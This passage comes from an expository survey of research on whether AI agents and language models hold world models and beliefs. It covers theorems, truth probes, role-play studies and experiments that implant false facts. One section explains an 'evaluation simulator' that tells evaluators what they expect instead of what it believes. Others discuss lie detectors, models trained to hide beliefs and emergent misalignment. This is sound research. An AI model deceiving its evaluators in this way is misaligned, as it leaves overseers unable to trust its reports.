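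Real agents make mistakes, which Richens and colleagues describe with a failure rate, *δ*. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability *q*, an agent with failure rate *δ* achieves it with probability at least (1 − *δ*)*q*. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might ring the bell when *k* is 2, because 38.3% is more than 60% of the alternative's 61.7%. The researcher's estimate would then be 0.2. But the robot could not ring when *k* is 1, because 14.9% is less than 60% of the alternative's probability. A limit on the agent's failure rate therefore limits the error in the researcher's estimate.

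### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The robot's goals have a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each push.

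If the agent's failure rate is at most *δ* on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a true probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent at depth 1,001 must determine the probability to within 0.065. The theorem also assumes more than its proof needs, since the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like the robot's for each probability.

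The argument requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at immediate goals, its choices need not place any limits on what the transition probabilities could be. If the robot only has to reach room B on its next move, for example, it should push the door whether the chance of getting through is 0.3 or 0.9.

A single long-term goal falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that the best fixed way of acting to maximise reward over time carries *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too little to specify 2,000 transition probabilities accurately.

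### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that chooses partly at random still has to favour the better goal when it is sufficiently better than the other, so the researcher can look for the point where the agent's preference changes. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because at one half an agent could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The estimates are also somewhat worse. For the sticky door, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 500 pushes, the guaranteed maximum error rises from about 0.02 to 0.03.

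Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals for agents that do not choose at random. Suppose the robot can aim either to get through on its next push or to fail on its next three. Its chance of getting through is 0.3 and its chance of failing three times is 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect robot chooses to fail. If it has to fail four times, the chance drops to 0.24 and it chooses to get through. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the probability of getting through on a push is between 0.276 and 0.318.

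The second assumption was that the agent can see the state of its environment. Suppose instead that the robot has no sensors. It can ring or flash and then act at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually have pushed the door from A ten times. If it chose the right goal, it succeeds as often as a robot that can see, so its choice still reveals the probability, although it will not find out whether it succeeded.

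Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and points out that it depends heavily on the goals. The goals refer to the real states of the environment, not to what the agent observes. If they referred only to observations, an agent that observed nothing would not need a model. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses well and does not explain how an agent that observes nothing could have learned to do so.

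### Training a system to report what it believes

An agent may have an accurate model but give answers that do not reflect it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a system to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their work, training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the system internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

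*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the problem precise with an AI weather reporter, which receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the reports. They also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not include. The agent may be able to infer this from the other measurements, but the developers cannot check its answer, so their feedback can depend only on what they conclude about the sunshine.

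The paper calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call gives an honest decision that is not truthful. If an agent has a sufficiently accurate model and enough information to settle the question, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Developers might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding true answers.

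Two theorems limit this hope. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that earns as much reward as possible gives the evaluators' answer, even where it believes something else. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator. The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some later, as in this invented example:

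| Weather report | Was the sun shining? | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: 9°C, heavy rain, strong wind | No | No | No |
| In training: 24°C, no rain, light wind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After training: 24°C, no rain, no wind | No | No | Yes |

In the last case, the agent has worked out that still, warm air means thick haze, but the evaluators would assume that a warm, dry day was sunny. Both agents earn full reward throughout training, so feedback on their behaviour cannot favour the honest one. If nothing else in the training process favours one over the other, it may produce either.

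The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that dishonest agents are likely. It depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, since any training process that cannot distinguish two agents might produce the wrong one. Real training has an inductive bias, which might favour honest agents or simulators. Anyone who claims a guarantee has to show which it favours.

In evaluation-conditioned training, developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it which kind it faces, and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may help get the model to report its own beliefs, but it could still learn to imitate a somewhat better human judge instead. Alternatively, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests basing the feedback partly on what researchers find inside the network.

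The impossibility theorem is compatible with the one about world models. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent competently pursues a known goal, and infer its model from its choices. The weather reporter's developers don't know its goal, which could be to give correct answers or to match the evaluators. An evaluation simulator may still know that the day was hazy. Developers could try offering it a choice between goals that depend on sunshine, but they would need to know when the sun was shining to confirm that it pursues those goals competently.

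### Where the information comes from

An extractor could be computing the knowledge itself rather than getting it from the system, as critics suspected of the nonlinear probe in the Othello study. Cryptographers deal with this by using secrets that no known efficient procedure can find without the prover's help. Richens and colleagues instead use an algorithm that receives only the agent's choices and does little more than find where they switch. If the robot picked its goals by tossing a coin, the algorithm's estimates would be worthless. However, the researcher has to describe the goals in terms of states such as "room A", so the algorithm does not show that the agent would divide its environment that way without being told.

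Richens and colleagues also suspect that experiments are circular if they change a network's internal state and check whether its behaviour adapts. They think that requiring a network to behave well after such changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This criticism seems too harsh on the Othello experiments, which measured whether the moves changed to fit the altered board rather than assuming that they would.

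### Agents that break the assumptions

The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's worst failure, but real agents often fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals at each depth tested. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the depth *n* of the goals the agents could handle increased. The method may therefore work under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in small environments.

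*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption cannot hold at every depth for an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness. For any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will make the agent exceed it. The original theorem still holds, because it concerns goals up to a fixed depth, but a general guarantee for long tasks is unrealistic. An agent that shops online may understand the login page and the checkout form well and little else, and its success may depend only on those steps.

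Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on them, the error in the estimated transition probability is roughly proportional to 1/*n* plus a term proportional to *δ*. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. Researchers can therefore use it to confirm that an agent has learned something they already know, but not to find out what the agent knows about an environment they don't understand.

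*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of agents built from language models as partial and spread across prompts, model weights, stored documents, tools and the code that controls the agents. An extractor that uses only an agent's choices would therefore attribute the world model to the whole system. Its results could not show whether the network knows how a website works or reads it from a file each time.

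### From recoverable information to belief

Richens and colleagues caution that although the agent's choices encode a model, the agent need not use it to plan, and the theorem does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows. An engineer could, for instance, calculate the best first action for every goal up to some depth and store the results in an enormous table, like the one in Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine. Anyone could recover the transition probabilities from the stored actions, although nothing in the table would calculate a probability or predict what happens after a push. Representationalists and interpretationists would probably disagree about whether the table believes anything about the door, for the same reasons as with Block's machine.

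Beliefs can also be wrong, and the theorem leaves little room for that. It concerns agents that choose nearly as well as possible in the real environment, so the model the algorithm recovers must be roughly true. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. If the robot mistakenly put the chance of getting through at 0.6, it would keep flashing the light until *k* reached 6, and the researcher would recover the mistaken estimate. A model recovered this way is much closer to a belief, but the second version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

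The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly, because the agent's choices then reveal little of what it has learned. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe could find the model in such a case when their algorithm could not.

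## Can a probe read what a language model takes to be true?

A system that plans badly may have learned much that its choices do not reveal, so many researchers look for a language model's beliefs in its activations instead. They usually use a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers could check an Othello probe against the board, but they can check a truth probe only against whether statements are true, not against whether the model takes them to be true. This limitation causes most of the problems with truth probes.

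### Training a probe on labelled statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Roughly half were true ("Scandium has the atomic number of 21") and the rest false ("Alan Turing invented the power loom"). They ran each statement through a language model and saved the activations at the end of the sentence, where the model can draw on all the earlier words. They then trained a small network on five of the topics to turn these activations into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and tested it on the sixth to see whether it had found something that true statements on different subjects share.

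Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They added a seventh topic, capital cities, and kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When the probes did badly on these, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new ones on all seven topics plus negated statements from one topic, and tested them on negated statements from another.

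| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, so it would score about 18% on the scientific facts. The actual scores suggest that negation affected the probes' output, but not nearly enough.

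Later probes have done better. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that separated truths from lies with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They conclude that when a model gives a wrong answer, it may still have computed the right one internally. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more varied training data to produce better probes, but they also raised an objection that more data would not easily resolve.

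### Replacing labels with consistency

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. If a model represents "The earth is flat" as false, it should represent "The earth is not flat" as true. The method therefore looks for a probe whose outputs for a statement and its negation behave like the probabilities of opposites. Write *p*⁺ for the output on the statement and *p*⁻ for the output on its negation. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

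loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 for everything. The confidence term, on the right, prevents this by requiring one of the outputs to be close to 0.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
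| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Training pushes a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 even if the model is only slightly confident, so the outputs cannot be the model's credences. The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can sort statements into two groups but cannot determine which group is true. Researchers decide afterwards which group to label true, so a probe of this kind never scores below 50%.

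Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. Their best model reached 84.8%. GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots, reached 62.1%.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA with simple sentences and their negations, the loss fell almost to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probes had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contains a negation, which also satisfies the loss. In one layer, they gave an average of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one, although only about half of each group was true. Burns and colleagues had included a step to keep the probe from using this difference, but it did not work on these sentences.

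### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many properties coincide with truth on any dataset researchers can label. They can label "Paris is the capital of France", but not "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the truths they can label are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would therefore score as well as one that detects truth, and researchers wouldn't notice the difference until they used it on a truth that few people believe.

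Dropping the labels does not help. For any statement *x* and any property *F*, the rules of probability guarantee that

P(*x* is true and has *F*) + P(*x* is false or lacks *F*) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth.

Even a probe that detects truth perfectly might not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. A probe could use a model's activations in the same way, because it is trained only to match the labels.

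Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied a property that usually coincides with correctness, the model's own later verdict on its answer. Four models answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and asked the models whether they believed each answer was correct. The models judged some wrong answers correct, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and rejected some right ones. Lu then looked for a direction in the activations that separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, and tested it on questions about films. Lu also did the reverse, finding a direction on the film questions and testing it on mathematics.

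In all eight tests, this direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. A randomly chosen endorsed wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected right answer 57% to 87% of the time. For a probe for correctness, that figure should have been below 50%. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked about it, so the probe was not simply reading the verdict.

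This result suggests that the probe would be poor at catching a model's mistakes, but it is also some evidence that the probe tracks what the model believes, since a belief probe should be wrong when the model is. Lu cautions that the signal may instead reflect the model's commitment to an answer, or how familiar or fluent the answer is. Lu also chose cases where the models gave confident verdicts, and did not alter the activations to see what would change.

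### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein had found that accuracy and consistency were each too weak alone. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the two philosophers proposed combining them with further requirements, for a total of four criteria that a representation can meet to different degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
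| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled facts, such as "Paris is in France" |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs fit together, including across logical combinations and rewordings | Check that "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same value |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works on different subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on the sizes of numbers |
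| Use | The model relies on the representation when producing its output | Push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for a rainy day |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonably mistaken, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, for example, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add to 1.

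Uniformity is required partly for a practical reason. If one way of decoding works on every subject, researchers can use it on questions whose answers they do not know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. They also mention early evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences.

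Use is the hardest criterion to test because how a belief affects a model's behavior depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive people needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but changing a belief would affect the two models' behavior differently.

Together, the criteria rule out many representations that could be mistaken for what the model takes to be true. A probe for "true and contains no negation" fails the coherence criterion, and a by-product that the model never uses fails the use criterion. A representation of what people commonly believe is harder to rule out. It would help a model predict what people write, so it could be accurate, fairly coherent, uniform and in constant use.

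Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models, using probes on both the main activations and single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data yielded directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to these models on some philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

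This is the best case so far for belief-like representations in language models, and it is stronger than accurate decoding alone. But the moderate coherence is a real weakness, because coherence distinguishes a belief about the world from a reaction to a particular sentence. Varied training data also rules out only the rival properties that vary within it.

### Playing a part

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible aether, as Darwin's contemporaries thought. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether playing a role changes what the model represents as true. They assigned 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B and had Claude Opus 4.6 write false statements that each persona would have accepted. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged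 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

They also tested behaviour by making the model assert a false claim, challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recording whether it defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table compares light training in a role with longer character training. Its last row covers "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. That row uses different false statements from the other rows, including denials of historical atrocities.

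| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the light training, the model nearly always identified itself as the persona, yet the probe scored the persona's false beliefs much as it had before. The model also usually abandoned those beliefs when challenged. It defended 65% of the statements that were both true and accepted in the persona's time, so it was not just giving in to pressure. Prompting alone also had little effect on what the model represented as true. Role-play of this kind seems to change what the model says more than what it represents as true, while deeper forms of training seem to change the representation itself.

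However, truth probes do not always work when a model is playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate right from wrong answers given under the same persona prompt. A probe can score better when the comparison mixes prompts, because it can detect the persona instead of the falsehood. This test also used the models' own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly probed statements that Claude had written.

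### Rewording and stability

A belief should stay the same when its wording changes, but the direction that a truth probe finds often shifts. Lu cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which the direction varied with the layer, the type of task, the instructions and the surrounding text. Other studies found directions that carried over to logical combinations and new kinds of question. Recent work describes a continuum of truth directions, from ones that are broadly shared to ones that are specific to a single subject.

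In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other attitudes. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, although the two beliefs look the same in isolation.

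Their probe classifies each statement as true, false or neither. They count a statement as believed if the probe's answer is "true", and as not disbelieved if the answer is "true" or "neither". The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. The stability of a belief *P* is then

*γ*(*P*) = share of the other statements *x* that the model does not disbelieve for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*

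To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the probability of *P* given *x*, they probe the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". For example, if *t* is 0.6 and there are five other statements, the probability of the belief about Oslo might stay above 0.6 given four of them but fall to 0.3 given the fifth, "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief's stability would then be 4/5, or 0.8.

Across 12 models, stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The probabilities were close to coherent, typically needing adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 to fit together. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average under repeated challenge than more stable beliefs with the same probability.

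This result is some behavioural evidence for the measure, which a score based only on activations would lack. Different models also tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements. Dies and colleagues point out that this could reflect how the models' beliefs are related, but it could also reflect the statements themselves or the shared probing method.

### Facts that a model never states

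If activations contain more than a model puts into words, a model might know the answer to a question that it always gets wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that makes this claim testable. They take a question, collect correct and incorrect answers, and score every answer by some method *S*. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that method, is

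*K* = share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which *S* gives the correct one a higher score

*K* is 1 for perfect knowledge. The strict definition also averages over different wordings of each question, but the experiment used one wording per question. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its activations gives a higher average *K* than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

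Their worked example asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Score from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
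| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, although the model would have answered "BMW" about three quarters of the time.

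Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

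Ranking answers to the same question is a good control because it cancels out the question's difficulty, much as a minimal pair cancels out the message of a sentence. But a probe can get a perfect *K* without classifying any answer as correct. In the Volvo example, it ranked the answers perfectly but gave even the best one a probability below one half. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the methods based on outputs had no such training, so some of its advantage might come from learning what a typical correct answer looks like. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

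### Does a model's own activity reveal more?

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may be detecting whether the model has stored the answer, or only whether the question is easy. Another model's activations can help to distinguish these explanations. If they predict the first model's success equally well, the probe may not be detecting anything specific to the first model.

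*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning for the task, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B itself at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. The paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that agreement between models was hiding such knowledge. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other model's success by predicting the first model's. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than the other model's activations did. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

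The models' own activations had a small advantage on factual questions and none on mathematics questions. They measured this by how often a probe scores a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. When they also allowed predictions from a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the three smaller models' own activations still led on factual questions by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. This closes about 5% of the gap to a perfect score.

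The difference makes sense because whether a model recalls who married whom depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem. The factual advantage also grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a memory.

These results make a successful correctness probe weaker evidence that a model knows what it knows, because most of what such a probe reads is also available from other models. They do not refute Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe read a question together with a proposed answer. If another model could rank the answers to the Volvo question, this would show that it had also learned about the bus, not that Gemma hadn't.

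### No answer key for beliefs

To test a belief probe properly, researchers would need examples labelled by what the model believes, but they only have labels for what is true. These labels are wrong wherever the model is mistaken, and researchers could correct them only if they already knew what it believed. Where the model is right, the labels match its beliefs but cannot show whether the probe detects belief or truth. The accuracy criterion has the same limit, because a probe loses accuracy when it correctly reports a false belief.

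*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why the obvious substitutes are inadequate. Instructing a model to lie may only lead it to play the part of a liar. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so contradictory answers in two conversations could both be honest. Training a model to have a certain belief does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to establish that the training worked.

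One way to establish what a model believes is to read its written reasoning. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used this check on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Lie detectors that had worked on models told to lie, including two kinds of activation probe, did much worse on these models. Another model that read the written reasoning did best, averaging 82% accuracy over lies and honest answers, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. The probes may have missed real beliefs, or the written reasoning may not have reflected what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

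Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that the evidence does not determine what a current model believes. If so, an interpretationist could accept that there is no fact about what the model believes, while a representationalist would expect there to be one but might have no way to find it.

Without an independent record of what a model believes, researchers can still check whether different imperfect measures agree. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models fine-tuned in character defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it remained when they replaced each claim's score with the change in that score during training. The plausibility of the claims therefore cannot fully explain the agreement between the probe and the models' behaviour.

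## Does a model believe a fact put in by training, or still know one taken out?

Researchers have no independent record of a model's beliefs, but they can partly make up for this by controlling what the model learns. They can train a model on a false statement, or train it to forget a true one, and compare it with a copy trained differently. Psychologists can rarely do anything like this, because nobody can raise the same child twice, once with a certain fact and once without it.

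Research on removing facts from models uses "knowledge" loosely, to mean any information about a fact that someone can still recover from the model. Whether this information counts as knowledge in a stricter sense depends partly on what it takes to recover it.

### Editing a stored fact

The most direct way to change what a model has learned is to alter the parameters that seem to store it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for these parameters using causal tracing. They asked a model where the Space Needle is and added noise to the landmark's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time from a run without the noise. Restoring activations in certain middle layers brought the answer back, which suggested that those layers retrieve the fact. The researchers could make a model give a different city by rewriting a set of weights in one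 such layer.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which looks for the layers where restoring an activation has the largest effect, doesn't reliably identify the best layers to edit. An intervention can therefore show that a layer contributes to an answer without showing that the fact is stored only there.

A changed answer after editing is also modest evidence that the model's belief has changed. Someone who believed the Space Needle was in Rome would plan a trip to see it differently and would wonder what the famous tower in Seattle was.

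### Implanting facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can take on a false fact. They used 24 false facts, each with a detailed story to support it, and tried three ways of implanting them in Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
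- Editing: they split each story into short claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, a descendant of Meng's method.
- Document training: language models wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the story as true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

In one false story, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believed the story should give a higher estimate. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

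Editing mostly failed these tests. An edited model often adopted one part or consequence of a story but not the rest. Prompting and document training both did well, except on some of the most blatant falsehoods.

The difference between prompting and document training appeared when the researchers challenged the model on the false fact. They told the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over several turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent with details from the story.

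Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were from one another. Greater variety made the model much more likely to use the fact in distantly related tasks but barely changed the results of direct questions, so direct questions alone would have missed much of the effect.

A belief that gives way to evidence is not necessarily shallow. When a simulated web search returned the true story, the document-trained models often abandoned the false one. But a search that returned the false story had a similar effect on the original model, which had learned the truth in the ordinary way. The first result alone therefore does not show that implanted beliefs are weaker.

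### Belief or pretence

A model might only be pretending to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that the false stories were true. The pretending model passed the direct questions, but did poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then put both models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the false fact was a subtle technical error or an event dated before the model's training data ended, the pretending model gave it up much more often than the document-trained model did. We would expect this if only the pretending model still represented the truth.

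The researchers also trained the model on some documents that opened with a warning that the text was false and intended to mislead a language model. The model could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet the warnings weakened only the most blatant false beliefs. When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend, it no longer accepted the false facts once they removed the instructions. This fits the finding of Sturgeon and colleagues that light training in a role changes a model's statements more than what it represents as true.

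The warnings also matter for whether this kind of training can produce knowledge. The researchers used the same procedure to implant some true facts. A model could firmly believe one of these facts, but it would probably have believed a false version just as firmly after reading similar documents, so its belief would be true largely by luck. Ordinary training text is a better source because it is more often right than wrong about such things.

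Some results are hard to describe as either belief or disbelief. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case of belief. A representationalist would ask whether the model has two conflicting representations or uses one of them only in certain settings.

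Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In at most 10% of cases, the model switched between treating an implanted fact as true and treating it as false during its reasoning. They point out that developers may not have trained current models to question their beliefs.

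### How the network represents an implanted fact

Behaviour cannot show whether a model represents an implanted fact as it represents facts it learned normally, so Slocum and colleagues also applied a truth probe, trained on ordinary statements, to the implanted ones. If the probe classifies a false implanted statement as true, they take that as evidence of real belief. If it classifies the statement as false, they take that as evidence that the model still represents the truth.

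After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. Prompted models often abandoned the false facts when challenged, so passing this test does not establish a lasting belief. The probe may have been detecting what the model accepted for that conversation. When the model was told to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's scores fell further for prompted facts than for facts implanted with documents.

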